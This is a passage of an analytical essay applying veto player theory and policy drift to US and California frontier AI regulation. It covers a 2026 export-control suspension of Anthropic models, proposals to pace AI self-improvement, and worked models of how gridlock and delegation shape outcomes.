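On 12 June Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend every foreign national's access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak,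 a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and said other companies' public models could find the same software flaws.

The government did not publish the directive, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely basis. Under that act, the Department of Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used this power for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly, and the two models had faced no export restrictions before. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government was using export-control law for a purpose it was not designed for.

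Callander and Krehbiel distinguish a statute from the policy an agency chooses under it. Whether permission to release Fable 5 was part of the status quo on 11 June depends on which of the two "status quo" refers to. The policy that day was to allow the release without a licence. If Commerce read its powers correctly, the statute also allowed it to require one, and it did so the next day without any change in the statute. A senator who had blocked a licensing bill in May would have preserved the statute, including the power that Commerce used in June.

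This baseline could be too elastic, because lawyers can find an argument for almost any use of a broad statute. If every such argument counts, then every policy was already part of the status quo. Ganghof criticizes researchers for adding veto players whenever they need them to explain a case, and the same criticism would apply here. A reasonable limit is to count a power only if an existing statute supports it and officials can use it without another veto player's consent, and to record separately how they currently use it. The export-control power qualifies, though the untested breadth of the June directive leaves some doubt about its limits. A general licensing scheme that rested on an executive order alone would not qualify.

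The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes this as a return to the status quo before the intervention, but also mentions a lasting risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models whenever it sees fit. Both descriptions are accurate, because the models were available again and the statute had never changed, but companies now knew how far officials were prepared to go.

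That knowledge seems to have affected what developers did. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the executive now controls releases without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank is a frequent critic of this administration, and OpenAI did agree to the request. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to agree, so calling the arrangement "voluntary" doesn't settle whether the executive controls releases.

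Adam Conner reported in October that the administration had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the things that remained unclear. This is a practical problem for the legal reading, because its main attraction is that people can look up the law, and they can't do that with an unpublished framework or a private letter to a company.

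### Why deadlock frees officials and judges

Veto player theory may explain why so much of this happened outside Congress. Tsebelis expects bureaucrats and judges to become more active and independent when the legislative status quo is hard to change. The legislature can overrule their interpretation of a law, but if the veto players can't agree on a new law, the interpretation stands.

An official's freedom to set the rules depends on the width of the gridlock interval. Suppose the official can choose any point on the strictness scale. The veto players at 30 and 70 can't agree to replace a choice between their positions, but if the official chooses 90, both prefer something looser and can overrule the decision. The official can therefore choose within a forty-point range without being overruled. With players at 45 and 55, the range shrinks to ten points, and with a single veto player it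 shrinks to zero.

An official can impose a policy that the legislature would have rejected. Suppose the rules start at 10. The player at 30 would veto a bill that set them at 60, because 60 is thirty points from their favourite policy and 10 is only twenty points away. But if an official moves the rules to 60, the player at 30 can't veto that decision, and can't restore the old rules afterwards because the player at 70 will refuse.

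Tsebelis cites several findings that fit this account. Nicos Alivizatos found that judges were most active in countries with many veto players. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament. The European Court of Justice became less activist after member states gave up the unanimity rule in the Council. Tsebelis acknowledges that the evidence is stronger for judges than for bureaucrats.

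Tsebelis's American examples are less convincing. He attributes the Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation and abortion to the many veto players in American politics, which let the court act without fear of being overruled. But those decisions interpreted the Constitution, so Congress and the president could not have reversed them with an ordinary statute even if they had agreed. Tsebelis himself says that a court is an additional veto player when it interprets a constitution, and that the argument about deadlock applies when it interprets statutes. Liability for AI is a better example, because if judges decide that a chatbot is a product, legislators can change that rule with an ordinary law, but only if all the veto players agree.

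Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell seem to reach the opposite conclusion about bureaucrats, arguing that systems like the American one produce very detailed laws, which leave agencies less freedom than in Britain. Tsebelis accepts that several veto players will try to restrict an agency when they write a law, but replies that they may disagree so much that only a vague law can pass. The statutes relevant to frontier AI are often old, and even a detailed statute can leave an agency a great deal of discretion over a problem it wasn't written to address. Congress wrote the export-control act in 2018, before anyone was selling access to a model like Fable 5, and could hardly have specified what the Department of Commerce might do about one.

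The Department of Commerce also differs from the independent officials in the theory, who gain freedom by exploiting disagreements among their political masters. The president, who is a veto player, can dismiss the secretary of commerce. A bill to undo the June directive would have needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In this case, deadlock in Congress mainly increased the White House's freedom.

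Judges could have limited that freedom, since deadlock gives them more room to act too. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which makes it riskier for agencies to stretch old laws. Export controls are a partial exception, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual form of judicial review. Anthropic complied with the directive, and the government lifted it within three weeks, so courts had little time to decide how far the power extends.

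Some critics of this arrangement now want legislation. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model. Either change would reduce the president's discretion, and would need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, or enough votes to override a veto. Any player who blocks such a bill preserves both the developers' permission to release models and the executive's power to suspend that permission.

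## The status quo as the path of rapid AI scaling

A senator who blocks a licensing bill leaves the law as it was, but the models companies train under it keep improving. Some people would call this trajectory the status quo, meaning the path they expect AI capability and investment to follow if nobody decides to change it. On this reading, the many veto players in American lawmaking protect continued scaling, and anyone who wants AI to stay roughly as it is today has to get a law past them.

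The argument starts from the premise that people judge a failed vote by what they expect to follow it. Oregon's voters cared about a rejected school levy because of what would happen to the schools. Legislators voting on an AI bill presumably think similarly, comparing what they expect if the bill passes with what they expect if it fails.

Scaling is likely to continue if the bill fails, because developers need no general licence to train a larger model, their rivals are trying to overtake them, and investors are paying for more chips. People who block the bill are therefore protecting an ongoing process rather than a fixed state, much as "no action" on a forest plan can mean continued logging and fewer trees every year.

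The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated assumption that the bill would have changed the path. If a bill only required developers to publish their safety frameworks, scaling would probably continue whether it passed or failed. A senator who blocked it would have kept the existing law in place but made little difference to scaling.

### Who describes the status quo this way

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, states this view most clearly in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter in the several years Congress can take to act. He bases this forecast on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more capable with more computing power. He thinks another year or two of scaling would probably be enough to get there, and worries that policymakers' first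 steps are already at least a year behind. In veto player terms, which he doesn't use himself, he is describing a status quo that changes while legislators negotiate.

Amodei has a financial interest in his forecast of rapid progress, because such forecasts help frontier AI companies like Anthropic raise money. But he also uses the forecast to argue for mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe releases, both of which would bind Anthropic.

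Some people who build the models share the concern. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He wanted companies to slow down, but added that pacing did not mean halting model training.

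Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, uses the term "status quo" in this sense in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applying it to a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' money. But Karpf also insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. This version of the trajectory reading suits veto player theory better than one that treats scaling as inevitable, because a veto could not protect scaling if no law could stop it.

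Other writers prefer to judge proposals by what AI can do at the time. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that safety campaigners had asked too early for binding rules on capabilities that did not exist yet. Such rules impose burdens immediately, before their benefits appear, and warnings that don't come true make officials doubt later ones. Leicht accepted that the risks were real, but thought campaigners should have built up expert public bodies first and pressed for binding rules once the dangers were more tangible. He conceded that this advice is less persuasive if capabilities jump suddenly.

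Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 he feared a law written in advance would miss the most important risks, so Anthropic supported transparency rules first. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived. A person can therefore accept the forecast of rapid scaling and still think legislators should wait, at least for a while.

### Level, rate and growth law

Even people who agree that the status quo is a trajectory may mean the level AI has reached, the amount it improves each month, or the percentage it improves each month. I will call the last of these AI's growth law.

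In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Suppose Congress does nothing for the next three years. This figure will stay the same if the present level continues, but it will double four times, to about 16 times its present value, if the present growth rate continues.

The third possibility is that it keeps rising by the same absolute amount each month. With a doubling time of nine months, the current monthly increase is ln 2 ÷ 9, or about 7.7 percent of today's figure. After 36 months, the total would be 1 + 36 × 0.077, or about 3.8, times today's figure.

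| Months from now | Same level | Same monthly increase | Same growth law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 16.0 |

Companies' stock of chips still grows in the first column of results, because Epoch's figure counts new chips and companies would keep adding them even if sales stopped growing. With sales doubling every nine months, all past sales equal a little under five quarters' worth at the present level. Twelve more quarters at that level would multiply the total by about three and a half, ignoring chips that wear out.

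When people in the industry talk about the trajectory, they usually mean the growth law, but growth laws change too. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since. Extending the 2023 rate for two more years would have predicted a 36-fold increase, while the later rate gives about sixfold. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

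The answer also depends on the measure. The computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by about 35.

Chips are only an input, and a measure of the models themselves has recently moved the other way. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the model evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156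 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

Over three years, the older rate would lower the loss by about 0.07 and the newer one by about 0.47. A legislator describing the trajectory in January 2026 would therefore have given a very different account from one describing it in November, although Congress passed no frontier AI law in between. The newer rate is based on less than a year of data from one company, which is weak evidence for a three-year forecast.

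### Which proposals keep the status quo

Congress could ban the training of any model more capable than today's best, or make developers wait before using a new model to build its successors. It could also require developers only to disclose their safety tests, or do nothing.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), he recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones.

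To compare the four, suppose that capability doubles every nine months, as chip sales do, and will keep doing so unless a new rule slows it. Suppose also that everyone obeys the rules and that developers go through one waiting period per doubling. Each doubling then takes eleven or twelve months instead of nine. After three years, capability reaches between 8 and 10 times its present level instead of 16, which is still well above the 3.8 times it would reach if it rose by the same amount every month.

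| Choice | Law in force | Today's capability | Today's monthly increase | Today's growth law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at today's capability | Changes | Keeps | Changes (slower) | Changes (slower) |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Changes | Changes (higher) | Changes (faster) | Changes (slower) |
| Disclosure duty | Changes | Changes (higher) | Changes (faster) | Keeps |
| No action | Keeps | Changes (higher) | Changes (faster) | Keeps |

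The cap would change the law the most, but it is the only choice that keeps AI as capable as it is now. Doing nothing leaves the law and the pattern of growth unchanged, so capability rises sixteenfold. Two people could therefore both claim to defend the status quo while one campaigned for a ban on larger models and the other against any new rule.

A disclosure duty differs from no action only in the first column. It might slow scaling, but only indirectly, for instance if a published test result frightened investors. A senator who blocks a disclosure bill is therefore a good example of someone protecting the existing law, but not of someone protecting the trajectory of scaling.

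The waiting period is harder to classify, because its real effect may be smaller than the simple calculation suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated it with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by this estimate his proposal falls well short of his own aim. The estimate comes from a single model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full.

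The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the car has to stop, and Anthropic is offering to slow it to 85. If he and the modellers are right, the wait departs only slightly from the present growth law. This may make it easier to enact, since veto players usually agree most easily on small changes.

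One problem with the cap is that somebody has to measure capability. Pachocki proposed using perplexity, an equivalent of pretraining loss, as a common measure. Each company would commit not to cross a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

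Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which a cap on pretraining loss would have allowed. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that companies under such a cap could spend the time finding better ways to train models, so progress might jump as soon as the cap rose.

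### Whether a path can belong in a winset

A strict reader of Tsebelis would object to treating the path of rapid AI scaling as the status quo. The winset contains alternatives that veto players can adopt. Congress can adopt a licensing rule but not a nine-month doubling time, so a trajectory seems to be the wrong kind of thing to compare with a bill.

The objection is correct about what legislators vote on. But they still have to compare passing a bill with letting it fail, and if they care mainly about results, their preference depends on what they think would follow from each. Legislators choose this way in Callander and Krehbiel's model, where the outcome can change while the statute stays the same.

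Suppose two veto players care only about how capable AI is in three years. One wants it to reach 4 times today's level and the other 12 times, and they can write a law that produces whatever level they agree on. If both expect 16 times without a law, the first accepts anything up to 16 and the second anything from 8 to 16, so they can agree to slow AI down to as little as half the level they expect without a law.

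If both expect 3.8 times instead, the first player accepts only 3.8 to 4.2, and almost nothing can pass. If both expect progress to stop where it is, they can agree on anything from 1 to 7, so they might pass a subsidy for AI research. The players, their wishes and their vetoes are the same in each case, so the forecast alone determines whether they restrain AI, leave it alone or promote it.

The analysis should therefore treat the trajectory as the players' forecast of what will happen if they pass no law. A researcher who picks the forecast after the vote can explain almost any vote, a danger Ganghof would recognize. To guard against this, researchers should fix the measure, the starting date and the time horizon before looking at what the legislators did, and use forecasts the legislators actually held.

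### Decisions that other people still have to make

When a temporary tax cut expires, the old rates return automatically. AI scaling, by contrast, continues only if investors provide money, suppliers deliver chips and local officials grant permits for data centers. Any of them could refuse, so it is doubtful whether continued scaling counts as a default.

Investors have played a growing part in this. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than they take in have to draw down their savings, borrow or sell shares. Borrowing and selling shares give outsiders more influence over how fast the companies can build.

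Developers can also change the path themselves. BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period and has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to work on safeguards. Both steps changed the path slightly without any change in the law.

One answer is that "no action" should include whatever other people will predictably do. In the railway example, it included the new road, even though somebody still had to decide to build it. Investors can also usually replace one another. If one lender refuses to finance a data center, another may agree, so no single lender has a veto.

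A legislator can treat continued scaling as the default with some confidence for the next few months, because it needs few new decisions over that period. The forecast also depends little on whether growth is assumed to be a constant amount or a constant percentage each month, since after three months the results are 1.2 and 1.3 times the present figure. After three years they are 3.8 and 16 times the present figure, and reaching 16 would take a long series of further investments. A claim about 2029 is therefore mostly a prediction about what investors and companies will choose.

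### Disputed forecasts

Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI is progressing now. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation for the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss, which is that OpenAI fixed a two-year failure to scale up its pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this explanation the one that other explanations must improve on. If it is right, the steep decline since February reflects catching up and should flatten out.

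Another forum user, nostalgebraist, examines an index of model capabilities in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which could mean that they adopted the same training method at different times. If so, progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further.

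Epoch AI also found an acceleration in three of its four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

Some evidence also points to faster growth. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and, according to a summary by Globaia, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. It considered the risk of still faster acceleration significant. However, METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

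Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that builds its own successors as not inevitable, but possible sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that the company wants AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to do this.

These disputes make any single estimate of AI's trajectory less reliable, but they don't support assuming that AI will stay at its present level. That assumption is also a forecast, and hardly anyone in this debate makes it.

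Disagreement about the forecast may sometimes make a law easier to pass. If a limit applies only once capability reaches 8 times its present level, a legislator who expects it to reach 3.8 times gives up little by voting for the law, while one who expects 16 times gains a good deal. Pachocki's proposal is similar, since how soon companies meet each limit would depend on how fast they progress. The legislator who expects slow progress might still object to the cost of monitoring, or fear that a later Congress would tighten the limit.

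### Whether a law could change the path

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) doubts that any one country's rules can do much about scaling. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he considers controlling the development of more capable models a different task and sees three obstacles to it.

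The first is verification. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, and even a biological weapons program may leave traces, such as suspicious orders of synthetic DNA. Koonin argues that AI development leaves nothing comparable, because a data center that trains a dangerous model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

He also expects governments to put their own interests first. They have repeatedly missed their targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and AI offers them military as well as economic advantages. Finally, AI has so many beneficial uses that governments would find restraint hard to sustain at home, where doctors, farmers and software developers would all have reasons to oppose it.

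Koonin concludes that governments should shape AI development instead of trying to prevent it. He would require American developers to keep detailed records of tests and incidents for a government body to inspect. He would also strengthen defences against misuse and seek narrow international agreements on the most dangerous applications. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier.

Koonin expects scaling to continue even if Congress passes strict rules, so he is, if anything, more confident than Amodei that it will continue. If he is right, a senator who blocks those rules mainly preserves American companies' place in global scaling, which would have gone on anyway.

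The claim about verification is too strong for the most capable models. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster, which is far from the frontier. The largest training runs use enormous sites that would be difficult to hide. Epoch AI can list the record-holders by name and date, from Colossus 1 in September 2024, with the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to a site with three times that capacity in June 2025. Koonin is more convincing when he says that an inspector who finds the building still can't easily tell what the computers in it are doing.

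His argument about self-interest is stronger, but how much it limits what an American law could achieve depends on how far ahead American companies are. Suppose the nearest foreign rival is six months behind and keeps up its pace. If Congress stopped American companies from training better models, the world's best model would stay the same for about six months, until the rival built a better one. The halt could last longer if the rival had been learning from American models, or if its government agreed to stop too. A veto of that law would therefore preserve at least six months of scaling, along with the American lead.

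## How unchanged law produces changing outcomes

The two readings of the status quo are compatible because one describes the law and the other describes what happens under it. If senators block every AI bill for five years, the federal statutes will stay the same but what happens under them will be very different, which political scientists call drift.

### Drift

Jacob Hacker developed the idea in 2004 and 2005 in studies of the American welfare state, where programmes remained in law but covered fewer of the risks that people faced. The minimum wage is the simplest example. Inflation reduces its real value, so employers who want a lower minimum can get one by blocking increases.

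Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define drift as a change in a policy's effects because nobody updates its rules to fit new circumstances. The rules and their interpretation stay fixed. In "conversion", officials use an old rule for a new purpose, as the administration did with export controls in June 2026. In "layering", legislators add a new rule on top of an old one.

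Hacker and Pierson's stricter 2010 definition of drift also requires that policymakers know of alternatives and fail to adopt them, either under pressure from intense minorities or because someone exploits a veto point. Galvin and Hacker allow for less deliberate cases, in which supporters of an update lack the votes or have other priorities. Even then, they write, "authoritative inaction does not preserve the status quo".

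Under drift, people who lost the original vote can get much of what they wanted by blocking amendments, while the winners have to get past every veto player again to keep what they had. Galvin and Hacker expect those hurt by drift to turn to states, courts and agencies, where their opponents have fewer vetoes. They consider these routes second-best, partly because states differ widely in their capacity and willingness to act.

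Drift eventually led to major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. These four cases were chosen because the drift was large, so they show how drift can reshape politics but not how often it ends in reform.

### A threshold that no longer fits

California's SB 53 may already be drifting. The statute itself fixes the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

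Anthropic's figure can fairly be compared with the statute's because both include the later stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes this about Anthropic's figure. A reply to that post points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models exceeded the threshold. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law only encourages it to report incidents involving its smaller models.

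Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs could miss some highly capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. So at least one company that benefits from the drift is asking legislators to correct it.

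SB 53's revenue test will probably cover more companies over time, because inflation and the growth of the industry both push companies over its $500 million threshold. Meanwhile, the computing test may cover fewer of the models that matter, even though the statute hasn't changed.

A legislator in 2025 could also have feared that a threshold based on computing power would come to cover too many models or too few. Larger training budgets would bring more models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while better algorithms would let capable models stay below it. Callander and Krehbiel's model applies to this kind of uncertainty.

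### Two periods and a changing world

Their model has two periods, and the outcome in each is *x* = *p* + *ω*, where *p* is the policy and *ω* is the state of the world. In the first period, *ω* is zero, so the outcome equals the policy. Between the periods, *ω* shifts by a fixed amount *γ*, up or down with equal probability, and everyone sees the direction before acting again.

In each period, the median legislator may propose a bill, which passes only if the pivots on both sides also agree. An agency then chooses a policy that the statute permits. Each player cares only about the outcome, and their loss is the square of its distance from the outcome they prefer, so an outcome 20 points away is four times as bad for them as one 10 points away.

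Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures outcomes by how much control the public has over AI. At 0, public authorities can neither see nor influence what developers do, and at 100, developers do nothing without official approval. The pivots want 30 and 70, and the median legislator wants 50. A statute sets policy at 60, and outside events may shift the outcome by 10 points. These numbers are invented, like those on the strictness scale, but this scale measures results instead of rules.

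If the agency has no discretion, the outcome is 60 in the first period and either 50 or 70 in the second. All three values lie between the pivots, so no bill can pass. There is statutory and policy gridlock but not outcome gridlock, because the statute and the policy stay fixed while the outcome changes.

The legislators would all gain if they could keep the outcome at 60, because large misses hurt them so much. They might promise to adjust the statute after the shift, raising the policy to 70 if the world falls and cutting it to 50 if the world rises. But they would not keep that promise. If the world rises, the pivot at 70 has exactly the outcome it wants and refuses to cut the policy, and if the world falls, the pivot at 30 refuses to raise it. In an interview with Edmund Andrews, *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics* (Andrews, 2015), Callander explains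 that politicians cannot write contracts with one another or bind a future Congress.

### Why legislators delegate

An agency can carry out the bargain for them. Suppose the statute lets the agency choose any policy, and the agency wants an outcome of 60. It sets the policy at 60 in the first period. It then raises the policy to 70 if outside conditions push the outcome down, or lowers it to 50 if they push the outcome up, so the outcome stays at 60.

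Every legislator's expected loss drops by 100, which is *γ*². For example, under the fixed rule, the pivot at 70 loses 100 in the first period and 200 on average in the second, or 300 in total. If the agency keeps the outcome at 60, the pivot loses 100 in each period, or 200 in total. Legislators who cannot agree on a new rule can therefore still agree to let someone else change it.

The agency is also safe from interference afterwards. Any bill that took back its authority and locked in a different outcome would make one of the pivots worse off, and that pivot would veto it. The supermajority requirement that kept legislators from adjusting the statute also protects the agency while it adjusts the policy. Callander and Krehbiel consider this a solution to the general problem of how a legislature can credibly promise to leave an agency alone.

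Both pivots have to accept the agency's aims. With these numbers, the legislators would give full discretion only to an agency that wanted an outcome between about 57.8 and 60.8. The pivot at 70 would reject anything lower, and the pivot at 30 would reject anything higher.

The range also depends on both pivots fearing the change. Suppose instead that everyone knows the outcome under the fixed rule will fall by 10, from 60 to 50. The pivot at 30 would then refuse an agency aiming at 60, because the outcome will move toward 30 without any concession. By the same arithmetic, the legislators could agree only on an agency aiming between about 54.2 and 55.5. Such an agency would hold the outcome steady, but below its present level. People who want to delegate power over AI may therefore get better terms before AI's effects are clear.

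### Why the cure is usually incomplete

The legislator who writes the bill can also use delegation to get a better result. Suppose the only available agency wants an outcome of 60, and the median legislator, who writes the bill, wants 50. The median legislator can offer a statute that lets the agency choose any policy up to about 62.7. If conditions push the outcome up, the agency still brings it back to 60. If they push it down, the agency would need a policy of 70 to reach 60, but the cap prevents this and the outcome is about 52.7.

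| Arrangement | Expected loss, pivot at 30 | Expected loss, median at 50 | Expected loss, pivot at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule at 60 | 1,900 | 300 | 300 |
| Free agency aiming at 60 | 1,800 | 200 | 200 |
| Same agency, policy capped at 62.7 | 1,607 | 154 | 300 |
| Free agency aiming at 57.8 | 1,540 | 120 | 300 |

The median chooses the cap so that the pivot at 70 is exactly as well off as under the fixed rule, and so just willing to vote yes. With this cap, the median and the pivot at 30 do better than with a free agency aiming at 60. But as the last row shows, a free agency aiming at 57.8 would serve both of them better still, without making the pivot at 70 any worse off. The capped arrangement does worse because it lets outcomes fluctuate, which hurts everyone.

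Callander and Krehbiel show that, when the median is far enough from the existing policy, legislators give the agency complete freedom in equilibrium only if its preferred outcome is exactly a certain value, 57.8 in this example. In every other case in which they delegate, they restrict the agency, and outcomes still change as the world changes. The results are mathematical and the paper does not test them against data. They also depend on legislators disliking large misses disproportionately. If a legislator's loss were simply the distance between the actual and preferred outcomes, these pivots would gain nothing from a steadier outcome.

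SB 53 delegates much less than that. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. A California State Assembly analysis describes these recommendations as guidance to the legislature, which would have to pass any change itself. One state office does have a narrow power of its own to let developers meet their duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule.

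In 2024 a California State Assembly committee proposed amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The governor vetoed SB 1047. The legislature then passed SB 53, which has weaker provisions for staying current, perhaps because a modest bill was more likely to be signed. If legislators are advised to lower the threshold but leave it unchanged under pressure from developers, SB 53 will meet even Hacker and Pierson's strict definition of drift.

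### When the world moves in one direction

Now suppose public control over AI falls by 10 points every year under a fixed law, as models become more capable and harder to supervise. Assume also that no agency has discretion, legislators meet once a year, the median legislator writes the bills, and everyone considers only the present outcome.

The outcome starts at 60. After one year it is 50, which the median likes best. In the second year it falls to 40, and the median joins the pivot at 70 in wanting more control, but the pivot at 30 refuses. In the third year it reaches 30, so the pivot who wanted the least control gets their preferred outcome without winning a vote.

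Nothing can pass until the outcome drops below 30. In the fourth year it reaches 20, and the pivot at 30 also wants more control. That pivot will accept at most 40, because 40 is as far from 30 as 20 is. Callander and Krehbiel's rule gives the same answer. It sets the new outcome at either the median's preferred point or twice the lower pivot's preferred point minus the present outcome, whichever is smaller. Here those values are 50 and 40, so the new outcome is 40.

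The new law comes two years after a majority first wanted a correction. The outcome has fallen by 40 points, and the law restores only 20 of them.

By then the state of the world, *ω*, has dropped to −40, so a policy of 80 is needed to produce an outcome of 40. The statutory level of regulation has risen by 20 points, but the outcome leaves the public with 20 points less control. A developer and a safety campaigner could each cite one of these figures to show that the other side had won.

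The decline might also be faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. Faster capability growth doesn't necessarily mean that public control falls faster, but it is a reason to repeat the example with a fall of 20 points a year.

| Year | Fall of 10: before the vote | Fall of 10: after the vote | Fall of 20: before the vote | Fall of 20: after the vote |
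|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The first law comes two years sooner when control falls faster, because policy spends less time in the range where one pivot welcomes the drift. That law restores the same 20 points of control. But the legislature then has to pass a stricter law every year to offset the drift, rather than every two years, as with the slower fall. Congress has not yet passed a statute on frontier AI.

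Delay changes the result too. If each negotiation takes a year, the first vote comes when the outcome has fallen to 10 in the slow case or 0 in the fast one. Either outcome is bad enough that the pivot at 30 will accept 50. The median gets a better law by waiting, just as Romer and Rosenthal's school officials did better when the alternative was worse, but by then public control over AI has nearly or completely disappeared.

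### Decay, which hurts everyone

In the example, drift caused gridlock because one pivot welcomed the decline. Sometimes no veto player welcomes the change. When cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century, they killed thousands of children under traffic rules that were not written for cars. Everyone agreed that the rules had to change, although drivers and pedestrians wanted different ones.

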